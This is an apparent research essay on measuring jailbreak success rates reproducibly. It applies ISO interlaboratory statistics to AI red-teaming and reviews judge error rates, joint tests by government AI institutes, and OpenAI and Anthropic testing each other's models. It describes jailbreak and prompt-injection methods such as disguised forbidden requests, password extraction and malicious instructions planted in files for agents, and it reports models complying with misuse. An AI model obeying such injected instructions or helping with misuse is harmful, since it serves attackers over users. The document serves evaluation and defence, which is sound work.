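| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 37 of 102 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | no successes to miss | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | no successes to miss | 0 of 98 |

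False positives can't explain the results for Grok and Gemini. People confirmed 188 of the 194 flagged answers from these two models as real successes. False positives also couldn't lift a weak jailbreak over the 75% threshold. The 95% interval for Gemini's false positive rate, the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged, goes up to 11.2%. Even at that rate, and if the evaluators missed no successes, a jailbreak would need to work on about 72% of requests to have an expected score of 75%. A few jailbreaks could have a much higher false positive rate than average, but probably not hundreds.

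Missed successes could be a more serious problem, because the 75% threshold makes the count very sensitive to them. If the evaluators missed 40% of successes on Claude, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 60% and have less than a 1% chance of reaching the threshold. The evaluators' miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown, because people found no real successes to measure it with. All three evaluators run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges can favour their own output.

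The answers that the evaluators didn't flag are a better test of whether they missed successful jailbreaks. People found no successes in 198 unflagged answers from Claude and GPT, so a rate above about 2% is unlikely. They found 58 in 206 unflagged answers from Grok and Gemini, or 28%. The evaluators' misses therefore made Grok and Gemini look safer than they were, and understated the gap between them and the other two systems.

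Some doubt remains about GPT-5.5. In the first round of labelling, people labelled five of its answers real successes that the evaluators had missed. The blind second review overturned all five labels. The team relabelled only the answers on which people and evaluators had disagreed, which could correct false disagreements but not uncover errors that both had made. If the first labels were right, about 5% of GPT-5.5's unflagged answers were successes, still far below the rates for Grok and Gemini.

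A larger limitation is that the team checked only one of the four ranked systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evaluators' error rates for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 could differ from those for the older models. This matters less for Claude Fable 5 if its service blocks a request before the model answers, because there is then no answer to misjudge. The service blocked all plain requests in every domain this way, but Timm and colleagues don't report the figure for jailbroken requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most plain requests about biology and cyberattacks but at most 20% in the other three domains, so its score depends more on the judge.

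The ranking of Grok and Gemini is less certain than the gap between these two and the others. Suppose a jailbreak works on 95% of the 72 requests in a domain, and the evaluators' errors are independent. With the miss rates in the table, it would have about a 42% chance of counting as universal on Grok and a 32% chance on Gemini. That difference is too small to explain why random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. But if the true miss rates were at opposite ends of their 95% intervals, 17.2% for Grok and 34.8% for Gemini, the chances would be 82% and 2%, and the judge's errors could account for the whole difference. Such an extreme combination is unlikely, and the miss rate for the strongest jailbreaks is probably lower than average for both systems, since hundreds of the expert's jailbreaks passed.

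Judge error may also have affected the results for biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four systems. The evaluators missed 20 of 60 real successes in biology, compared with 5 of 44 for cyberattacks. With a third of successes missed, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the threshold. Blocking is another possible explanation, since Google's service stopped at least 97% of plain biology requests before the model answered, and SpaceXAI's stopped more than 80%.

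To measure directly how often judges miss harmful answers from the strongest models, people would need examples written in those models' own styles. If 1% of attempts succeed, they would have to read about 5,000 random attempts to find 50 such answers. The developers could supply them much more easily by running the same models without their safeguards. Laboratories that exchange transcripts could then check whether their judges also agree on these answers.

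## How measurement science compares laboratories

Laboratories can exchange transcripts to see whether their judges agree, but this doesn't show whether they attack a system equally well or set it up the same way. Several laboratories have to test the same system to measure the combined effect of these differences. Chemists and microbiologists routinely do this with samples of the same material, and call it an interlaboratory comparison.

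The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes the main method in its 5725 series of standards. According to the first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a difference between two batches of a product does not indicate a real difference in quality if measurement variation could account for it. The same reasoning applies to differences between two developers' models.

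### Eight laboratories and four coals

In a typical comparison, an organiser prepares a batch of material, divides it into identical samples and sends them to the laboratories. Each laboratory follows the same written method, with one operator measuring the material several times within a short period on the same equipment. The spread of results within a laboratory shows the method's repeatability, and the spread between laboratories shows its reproducibility.

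The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021), which reproduces the second part of the ISO series, gives an example in which eight laboratories measured the sulphur content of four coals. On the second coal, one laboratory got 1.39%, 1.36% and 1.37%, while another got 1.23%, 1.18% and 1.20%. Each laboratory's results were within 0.05 percentage points of one another, but the two averages differed by 0.17 points, a difference neither laboratory could have discovered by repeating its own measurements.

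The ISO model treats each result y as a sum of three parts:

y = m + B + e.

Here m is the general mean, the average that all laboratories would get for that coal. B is the laboratory effect, which stays the same while one laboratory repeats its measurement but differs between laboratories. The last part, e, is the repeat error, which changes with every measurement. If B and e are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

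σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²,

where σ_R² is the reproducibility variance, σ_L² the variance of the laboratory effects and σ_r² the repeatability variance.

To estimate these, a statistician first calculates the variance of the results within each laboratory and averages these variances to get σ_r². The laboratories' averages vary partly because of B and partly because averaging n results leaves some repeat error, with variance σ_r²/n. The statistician therefore subtracts σ_r²/n from the variance of the averages to get σ_L². The last column below follows from the two before it.

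| Coal | Average sulphur content | Repeatability standard deviation | Reproducibility standard deviation | Standard deviation of laboratory effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.690% | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 1.252% | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 1.667% | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 3.250% | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.052 |

For the four coals together, the standard gives a repeatability standard deviation of 0.022 and a reproducibility standard deviation of 0.045, so differences between laboratories account for about three quarters of the reproducibility variance. The method is still current. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the latest edition of the second part, mainly corrects typing errors and updates references.

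Another part of the series, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003), uses these standard deviations in a rule for comparing two results. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of differences are within 1.96 of these larger standard deviations, which is about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) of the original ones. Two sulphur measurements by one laboratory should therefore usually be within 2.8 × 0.022 = 0.06 points of each other, and two by different laboratories within 2.8 × 0.045 = 0.13 points.

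Suppose one laboratory finds 1.25% sulphur in one supplier's coal and another finds 1.35% in a second supplier's. The difference of 0.10 percentage points is no evidence that the coals differ, because the two laboratories could easily have got these results from the same coal.

### Adapting the model to yes-or-no results

The coal model assumes results on a continuous scale, but a judge scores a jailbreak as either a success or a failure. Wilrich adapted the model to tests with two possible results, such as tests for bacteria, in *The determination of precision of qualitative measurement methods by interlaboratory experiments* (2010). ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods and their results* (2021) explains his version and several alternatives.

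Wilrich counts a positive result as 1 and a negative result as 0. If laboratory i gets a positive result with probability p_i, and p is the average of these probabilities over all laboratories, then its j-th result is

y_ij = p + (p_i − p) + e_ij.

The three terms again represent the general mean, the laboratory effect and the repeat error. With L laboratories and n results from each, the estimates are

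s_r² = n / (n − 1) × the average of p_i(1 − p_i),

s_L² = [ Σ (p_i − p)² / (L − 1) ] − s_r² / n,

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²,

with the observed rates in place of the true probabilities. If s_L² comes out negative, the statistician sets it to zero.

In one of ISO's examples, ten laboratories each tested five nominally identical samples for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Eight laboratories detected it every time, and the other two each detected it three times out of five. The estimated variance between laboratories is 0.016, a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points in the detection rate. If all ten laboratories had been equally good at detecting the bacterium, differences this large would occur about 4% of the time.

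With yes-or-no results, the repeatability variance is a poor measure of how carefully a laboratory works. A careless laboratory would get more scattered results in the coal test, but in a yes-or-no test the variance is p_i(1 − p_i), which depends only on p_i and is largest when half the results are positive. Suzuki, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2012), in *Recent Developments in Precision Evaluation in Non-Quantitative Measurements*, report a related objection by Uhlig and colleagues, who argue that Wilrich's estimate of reproducibility is inadequate because it depends on the true rate.

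Jailbreak success rates vary widely between systems, so laboratories can disagree more on some systems than on others. If laboratory effects have a standard deviation of seven points on a system with a 30% success rate, the standard deviation can't be the same on a system with a 1% rate, since no laboratory can report a rate below zero. The laboratories would have to test both weak and strong systems to find out how much they disagree on each. For continuous measurements, the ISO series recommends about five materials that cover the normal range.

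### Five laboratories and one model

Suppose five laboratories test the same model with the same jailbreak. Each collects 200 independent answers, and they report attack success rates of 20%, 24%, 31%, 35% and 40%. The average is 30%, and the standard deviation of the five rates is 8.1 percentage points.

Chance would produce some of this spread even if the laboratories' methods were identical. The repeatability variance is 0.206 for a single answer, so the chance variation in a rate based on 200 answers has a standard deviation of √(0.206 / 200), or 3.2 points. Variances subtract, so the standard deviation of the laboratory effects is

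√(8.1² − 3.2²) = 7.4 points.

A chi-squared test, which ISO describes for this purpose, checks whether chance could explain the whole spread. The test statistic is

χ² = n × Σ (p_i − p)² / [ p(1 − p) ] = 200 × 0.0262 / 0.21 = 25.0.

If five laboratories shared one true rate, a value this high would occur about once in 20,000 comparisons, so the laboratories almost certainly did something differently.

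By the ISO rule, two such laboratories testing the same model could differ by up to 2.8 × 8.1, or about 23 points. If chance were the only cause, the limit would be 9 points. So if one laboratory reports 20% for developer A's system and another reports 40% for developer B's, the gap doesn't show that A's system is safer.

Collecting 2,000 answers from each laboratory would nearly eliminate the chance variation but lower the limit only from 23 points to 21. Adding more laboratories would help much more, because averaging their results also reduces the laboratory effects. One laboratory could also test both systems, which would remove the part of its effect that is the same for both but leave any part that differs between them.

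Five laboratories are too few to measure the laboratory effects precisely. If these effects follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation, estimated at 8.1 points, has a 95% interval of 4.8 to 23 points. The limit for a difference between two laboratories could then be from 14 to 65 points. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), which reproduces the 1994 edition of the first part of the ISO series, says that 8 to 15 laboratories are common. Using ten laboratories instead of five reduces the uncertainty in the reproducibility standard deviation by about a third.

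The number of independent laboratories can also differ from the number of organisations. The standard defines a laboratory as a combination of operator, equipment and test site, so one organisation with two separate teams can count as two laboratories. By the same logic, five organisations that use the same attack software and the same judge share much of their equipment. Their results may agree closely, but this doesn't show how much they would differ from those of a team using other tools.

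The laboratories' results may also form clusters. The ISO method works for most distributions of laboratory effects that have a single peak. If half the laboratories use a lenient judge and half a strict one, the distribution may have two peaks, and a single standard deviation would describe neither group well. Reporting the results for each judge separately would then be more useful.

### Why the answers have to be independent

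The calculation above treats the 200 answers as independent draws with the same chance of success. Jailbreak tests often violate this assumption because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others.

Suppose each laboratory chose its own 20 requests and tried each one ten times. If every request either always succeeds or always fails, ten attempts provide no more information than one. The chance variation is then √(0.206 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. This is more than the observed spread of 8.1 points, so the five results would be compatible with no laboratory effect.

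The error can also go the other way. If all five laboratories used the same 200 requests, and every request always succeeded or always failed under a given laboratory's procedure, each laboratory would get the same result every time it repeated the test. Chance would explain none of the spread, and the standard deviation of the laboratory effects would be the full 8.1 points.

Laboratories can check this by running the whole test twice. Each run's success rate is then a single result on a continuous scale, as in the coal example, and the difference between a laboratory's two rates directly measures its repeat error. Anything that normally varies between runs should vary here too. For example, a laboratory that normally chooses new requests each time should do so for the second run, or the repeat error will look too small.

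### The chance that two results match

ISO also describes two measures that are easier to explain to people without statistical training. Accordance is the probability that two results from the same laboratory match, and concordance is the probability that two results from different laboratories match. If the laboratories have no effect on the results, the two should be about equal. Suzuki and colleagues show that these measures are closely related to Wilrich's variances:

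accordance = 1 − 2s_r² and concordance = 1 − 2s_R².

Accordance and concordance are poor measures for comparing attack success rates because both concern single answers. Laboratory effects account for less than 3% of the variance of a single answer, but for most of the variance of a rate based on 200 answers. For the five laboratories, accordance is 58.8% and concordance is 57.7%. This small difference seems to suggest that it hardly matters who runs the test, even though the highest success rate is twice the lowest.

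A further measure, the concordance odds ratio, is the odds of a match within a laboratory divided by the odds of a match between laboratories. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and here it is about 1.05. ISO describes a test of whether such a ratio could be due to chance. The test treats the two match percentages as counts out of 100 pairs each, however many results the laboratories collected. For the five laboratories, it would compare about 59 matches with 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

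When there are few results, the test based on matching pairs can also disagree with a direct comparison of the laboratories' rates. For the *Listeria* trial, the direct comparison gave a probability of 0.04, but the test based on pairs gave 0.34. In a trial of a test for chemicals that cause skin allergies, five laboratories each tested one chemical three times. Four got three positive results and the other got one. The direct comparison gave 0.14 and the test based on pairs gave 0.01. With a 5% threshold, the two methods would lead to opposite conclusions in each trial. The direct comparison is more trustworthy because it uses the actual number of results.

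### Proficiency testing

The coal trial evaluated a measurement method. Proficiency testing uses a similar arrangement to evaluate the laboratories themselves, and has its own standard, ISO 13528. An organiser sends every laboratory the same item and compares each result x with an assigned value X. The usual score is

z = (x − X) / σ_pt,

where σ_pt is a standard deviation that represents acceptable performance. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means that the result is unacceptable.

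If the organiser of the five-laboratory test uses an assigned value of 30% and sets σ_pt at 4 points, the z-scores are −2.5, −1.5, 0.25, 1.25 and 2.5. The laboratories with the lowest and highest rates would both receive a warning. If σ_pt were 3 points, both would fail.

The organiser should choose σ_pt according to how accurate the results need to be. If the organiser instead used the observed standard deviation of 8.1 points, every laboratory would pass with a score between −1.3 and 1.3. When the assigned value and σ_pt are the mean and standard deviation of the same five results, no score can exceed 1.79 in either direction, so all five laboratories would pass however badly they disagreed.

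The assigned value can also be wrong. An organiser who doesn't know the right answer may use a consensus of the participants, such as their median. Suppose the true success rate is 40%, but four of five laboratories use a judge that misses half of all successes and so report about 20%. With a median of 20% and σ_pt at 5 percentage points, the laboratory that correctly reports 40% gets a z-score of 4 and fails. This is a serious risk for jailbreak tests, since different judges can make the same mistakes.

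### Reference materials

A reference material avoids this problem if its value comes from a better source than the laboratories under evaluation. A chemist might use coal whose sulphur content a standards body has certified. The ISO series calls the agreed figure an accepted reference value, which may come from scientific theory, from the work of a national or international organisation, or from a collaborative experiment.

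Jailbreak testers could use two kinds of reference item. They could check a laboratory's judge against a set of answers that people have carefully scored. They could check the whole procedure, including the attack, by running it on a frozen open-weight model with a fixed system prompt and fixed settings. The model's reference value would have to come from a large test in which people checked the scoring.

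With the laboratory effects from the five-laboratory example, the ISO rule would treat a single laboratory's result from 200 answers as suspect if it were more than about 16 points from the reference value. For the average of five laboratories, the limit would be about 7 points. These limits describe normal variation among such laboratories and do not establish whether a result is accurate enough to compare developers.

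A reference item is also useful within one laboratory. If a laboratory tests the same frozen model every month and the jailbreak's success rate drops from 30% to 15%, the model can't be the cause. The laboratory may have changed its attack software, or the company that hosts its judge may have updated the judge. Without the frozen model, the laboratory might have attributed lower success rates on commercial systems to better safeguards.

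Standards Malaysia advises telling each laboratory how far it was from the general mean, but says the laboratory shouldn't use this figure for calibration. Under that advice, a laboratory that scored 10 points too high on the frozen model would not subtract 10 points from all its other results. One problem with such a correction is that the laboratory effect may differ from one material to another. In the coal trial, laboratory 3 had the lowest average of all eight on the third coal and the highest on the fourth. A correction based on the third coal would have moved its result for the fourth even further from the mean.

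### Commutability

A reference material is useful only if it behaves like the real samples it stands in for, a property clinical chemists call commutability. For example, a freeze-dried blood sample may react differently from fresh blood with one laboratory's reagents but not with another's. Two methods could then agree on the reference sample but disagree on patients' blood, or the reverse.

The same can happen with jailbreaks. Suppose two laboratories use different judges on the same answers from three current systems and from a frozen model that they want to use as a reference. Only the judges can cause a difference in their results.

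| System | Success rate with judge X | Success rate with judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Current system 1 | 6% | 10% |
| Current system 2 | 15% | 19% |
| Current system 3 | 28% | 32% |
| Frozen model | 20% | 20% |

If the frozen model's reference value is 20%, both judges look unbiased. But on each current system, judge Y's figure is four points higher than judge X's, so at least one of them is wrong. The frozen model isn't commutable for these two judges. This could happen if the frozen model refuses in short, standard phrases that both judges classify correctly, while the current systems give long, cautious answers that judge Y wrongly classifies as compliance.

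To test commutability, laboratories have to use several methods on both the reference item and a range of real systems, as in the table. They have to repeat the tests as new systems come out, because developers keep changing how their models answer. Human-scored answers have the same weakness. For example, a laboratory that had validated the HarmBench classifier only on Gao's answers would have greatly overestimated how well it works on more difficult ones.

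Unlike a commercial system, a frozen open-weight model also usually comes without the developer's filters, so two laboratories can't use it to check whether they treat a blocked or interrupted answer the same way. For that, the reference item would need its own frozen filters.

### Where the analogy with chemistry breaks down

The ISO method assumes that every laboratory measures the same item in the same way, and that the item doesn't change until every laboratory has measured it. An organiser can seal coal in a container to preserve it, but has no way to stop a closed model from changing. The developer may update the model or its filters between two laboratories' tests, and the change would look like a laboratory effect. The developer may also give one laboratory's account different safeguards from another's.

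Some physical measurements pose similar problems. The standard mentions an oil storage tank, which laboratories can't send to one another, and the flow of water in a river, which constantly changes. In such cases the laboratories have to go to the item and measure it under conditions as close to identical as possible. For a closed model, this would mean testing at the same time, through accounts with the same permissions. It would be better still if the developer promised not to change the system during the test.

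Unlike coal, a developer can also react to being measured. If it notices an attack, it can block it or ban the account, so the laboratory that tests last may face a stronger system than the one that tested first. The ISO method also requires independent results, meaning that no result influences a later one. Adaptive attacks violate this by design, because the attacker learns from each attempt. A laboratory could still treat a complete attack as one result if it started each repetition without using anything it learned from the last one. This is easier with automated attackers, because people can't choose to forget what worked.

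When people search for jailbreaks, the laboratory effect also includes their skill. Chemists treat differences between operators as error, which a better-written method should reduce. But a team that finds more jailbreaks than other teams may be better at the task, and its result may be the most informative about what a determined attacker could do. Averaging that result with those of weaker teams would make the system look safer than it is.

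The written method itself may be too sensitive to small variations in procedure. According to the standard, these shouldn't produce unexpectedly large changes in the results. Jailbreak tests can fail this requirement badly, as Park and colleagues showed by making small changes to the system prompt. Large differences between laboratories may therefore mean that the method leaves out an important detail, not that some laboratories are incompetent. Government institutes have found such details in their joint tests of AI models.

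The most fundamental difficulty is that the method partly defines the quantity it measures. This also happens with physical materials. Pitch softens gradually as it warms, so its "softening point" is the temperature at which it softens in a standard test called ring and ball. The ISO series notes that many technical situations have no true value independent of the method. Even with a standard method, a trial can go wrong in ordinary ways. When 16 laboratories measured the softening point of four pitch samples, the organisers chose the wrong material for one of the samples, one laboratory at first applied the method incorrectly, and another was missing a sample.

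An attack success rate similarly depends on the number of attempts, the choice of requests and the definition of a harmful answer. Laboratories that agree on all of these can measure the rate reproducibly, but the more they fix in advance, the less their result covers. If every laboratory uses the same jailbreak, settings and judge, close agreement shows that they can all measure how well that jailbreak works under those conditions, but a real attacker can choose a different jailbreak.

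## Joint tests of the same AI model by several laboratories

AI testers have run few trials like the one with eight laboratories and four coals. The closest took place in October and November 2024, when government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, all members of an international network of such institutes, ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to learn how to test a model together, and used some of these tests even though they knew that models already did very well on them.

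### The 2024 pilot

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results of two tests that all three institutes ran. One, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems, each with one correct answer. The other, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall.

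| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after checking | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The last row is calculated from the three results above it. For the first GSM8K results, the mean is 93.7%, and the standard deviation is

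√[ (2.7² + 1.1² + 3.8²) / 2 ] = 3.4 points.

Chance is unlikely to explain a spread this large. The UK and US institutes give error margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Even these margins are too large for comparing the institutes' results, because a hard or easy set of questions would affect all three alike.

The institutes had also used similar methods. Each showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. To find the cause of the gap, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answer and that their software picked out the final answer differently. If a limit cuts the model off before it finishes, or the software misreads the answer,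 a problem the model solved can count as a failure. After the institutes fixed the code, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, and the variance between institutes fell by about 93%.

Results from two such institutes could differ by up to about 9.5 points before the correction and 2.4 points after it, according to the ISO 5725 rule for comparing two laboratories. These limits are very rough because they are based on only three institutes. The 95% interval for the corrected standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

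The corrected results are also weaker evidence of agreement than three matching first results would have been, because the institutes already knew whose score differed from the others. If the US and UK had shared a bug, Singapore's correct result would have looked like the mistake. The institutes discussed registering their methods before testing, which would make it harder to adjust a method until its result matches the others.

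The gap of almost ten points on the reading test came from deliberate choices. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples. Singapore added four examples to basic instructions and scored 4.2 points higher than the UK. The US gave no examples, but it had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining more detailed instructions. It scored 9.4 points higher than the UK, though the results can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the instructions.

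The institutes measured different things, how well the model reads with little help and how well it reads with a lot, so debugging could not have closed this gap. Jailbreak testers face the same choice when they decide how much effort to put into an attack. The institutes dealt with the difference by reporting the range of results across strategies instead of a single score.

The pilot included no jailbreaks. GSM8K needs neither an attack nor a judge, and scores near 100% can differ only slightly. Results would probably differ more between laboratories testing jailbreaks, because they would have to match the attack and the judge as well as all the settings that mattered here.

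### The 2025 exercise on languages

The network included jailbreaks in its second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. Most of the 699 prompts were plain requests about crime, privacy and intellectual property, but 251 were jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are meant to override a model's instructions. Some of these were attempts to extract a password or another customer's bank balance, so a successful attack didn't always mean that the model had helped with serious harm. The testers also put the system instructions and the attack in one message, which made it harder for the models to identify which instructions had priority.

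Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and institutes from the other countries checked the answers in languages they knew. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a slightly different computing environment would change the results. Their sections of the report don't compare these results with Singapore's. The report says only that repeated runs in English and Japanese were "sufficiently consistent".

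In this exercise, the choice of language greatly affected the comparison between developers. Japan reports that the attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on one model and 23% on the other in English, but 63.7% and 33% in Japanese. Australia found that the models handled 65% and 67% of the attacks acceptably in Mandarin, which means success rates of about 35% and 33%. With 251 prompts, chance could easily explain the small gaps in English and Mandarin, but not the 31-point gap in Japanese.

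If the AI judge scored the Japanese attacks, part of that gap could come from the judge. Its verdicts differed from people's for 18.9% of answers in Japanese, the most of any language, followed by 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In every language tested with jailbreaks except English, disagreement was most common on the jailbreaks. This was usually because the judge accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one French test, the model refused to reveal a password but mentioned it in the refusal, and the judge counted this as a successful defence.

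Japan also published detailed figures for 400 plain requests, which show how such errors affect a comparison. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) | 12.8 points |
| Unacceptable answers, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) | 7.5 points |
| Share of unacceptable answers that the judge caught | 51% | 37% | 14 points |

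The judge never flagged an answer that people accepted, but it missed more than half of the unacceptable ones. It ranked the models correctly but greatly understated the gap between them. The judge and the labellers may disagree more than these figures show, because the labellers could see the judge's verdict and the model's name. Japan recommends hiding both in future.

Labellers at different institutes also applied different standards. When an answer accidentally repeated a password, the Chinese labeller counted the attack as successful and the English labeller didn't. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may come from the labellers. One person labelled all the Telugu answers and marked many as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, so the model's poor Telugu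 made it look safer.

Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, and trying different judges and different wordings of the judges' instructions. They also recommend automatically flagging borderline answers for people to review, writing clearer rules for labelling those answers, and running the tests several times in every language.

In the second part of the exercise, on cybersecurity, the UK ran all the main tests of Mistral Large. The members agreed on the prompts in advance, and according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had in the pilot. But because only one institute ran the main tests, nobody could measure how much the results depended on who ran them.

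### The 2025 exercise on agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. The network published its first account of the exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led another, on cybersecurity.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Singapore's part. Singapore tested two models in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. A third type was risky because it left out important details. These three types include prompt injections but not jailbreaks in which the user disguises a harmful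 request.

One model passed 33% to 57% of its attempts, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. An attempt also failed if the agent refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, so these figures don't measure resistance to attack. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Two AI judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, more than the single judge had in any language in the previous exercise. Agents' actions may be harder to judge than conversations, but the judges, models and tasks had also changed. To avoid influencing the people labelling, the organisers had moved the judges' verdicts out of the main labelling sheet, which could have increased the measured disagreement even if the judges were no worse.

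In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. They sometimes mistook a malicious task, such as moving money out of stolen accounts, for a harmless one. France pointed out that the judges didn't need to decide this, because the organisers already knew which tasks were malicious. It wrote new instructions for a judge to report only what the agent had done, and tried them on another model as a proof of concept. South Korea varied the model's temperature and size. It found that temperature had no significant effect and that larger models generally passed more often. These variations are useful for designing tests, but they aren't repeats of Singapore's test.

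The cybersecurity part came closer to a comparison of laboratories. According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two public tests to check that their set-ups were consistent. They all used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied different settings. The summary doesn't report how closely the first results matched. The tests also measured how well the models could hack, not whether they would refuse to.

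One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other was largely unaffected, so setting both to the same temperature could favour one of them. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test. It also advises testers to check that every task can be completed, since the agents ran into software faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass for ambiguous tasks, and testing the judge's instructions before relying on them.

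It is unclear whether the network ran another exercise in 2026. The full reports published that year describe the 2025 tests. In July 2026, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, still described the language exercise as "recent joint testing", but this is only weak evidence that no later exercise took place.

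### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic simultaneously ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly reflect the models' training.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Its main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions. An automated judge scored how harmful each answer was, and OpenAI reported the average safety score for the worst tenth of attempts. By this measure, the two Claude models did slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. But when researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that most of this difference came from errors by the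 judge.

The judge made mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude's answers. It tended to recognise blunt refusals but misread answers that steered the user towards something harmless. For example, it counted one answer as a failure even though Claude had told a landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to every tenant.

Scoring only the worst tenth of attempts can greatly magnify such errors. Suppose two models give no harmful answers, but the judge wrongly gives the maximum harm score to 1% of the first model's answers and 3% of the second's. These false alarms would make up 10% of the first model's worst tenth and 30% of the second's. The safety scores would be 0.9 and 0.7, a gap of 20 percentage points from a two-point difference in the judge's error rate.

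Judge errors don't explain all the differences between the models. OpenAI's older models without reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were clearly easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models. The reasoning models also had different weaknesses. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about history. OpenAI's o3 resisted these better and failed mainly on encoded requests, some translations and combinations of attacks. The Claude models sometimes resisted requests translated into rare languages only because they didn't understand them.

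In a second test, each model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, however the user tried to persuade it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. It was good at resisting appeals to authority or sympathy, which often worked on o3, but o3 was better at resisting claims that the tutoring rules had changed.

OpenAI says it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. Several conditions were unequal, and they didn't all favour the same company:

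- **Source of the attacks:** In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed attacks that people had developed against its own models, which gave Claude an advantage.
- **Missing instructions:** OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message" with high authority, and Claude has no equivalent. OpenAI left it out of the tutor comparison to keep conditions similar, although adding it raised o3's score to above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's to above 0.75.
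- **Test software:** Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that doesn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.
- **Judges:** Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have introduced bias.

The last two points come from *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. It adds that in some tests Anthropic wrote the start of the model's answer, which outside users of OpenAI's API couldn't do.

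### Why an exchange is not an interlaboratory comparison

o4-mini was generally robust in OpenAI's main jailbreak test, but in Anthropic's tests it was much more willing than the Claude models or o3 to help with simulated misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* obscures this difference by reporting that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks.

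Both findings can be right. OpenAI disguised a fixed set of forbidden questions, while Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold long simulated conversations, in which o4-mini often complied with little more than a direct request. The companies also used different judges and software. In an interlaboratory comparison, every laboratory runs the same test, but here the test differed too, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the test and how much from the laboratory.

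Each company also had a commercial interest in the result and knew its own models far better than the other company's. Even with identical tests, two laboratories would have been too few to measure how much the choice of laboratory affects results. The exchange was more useful for finding weaknesses that a company's own tests had missed, one of its stated aims.

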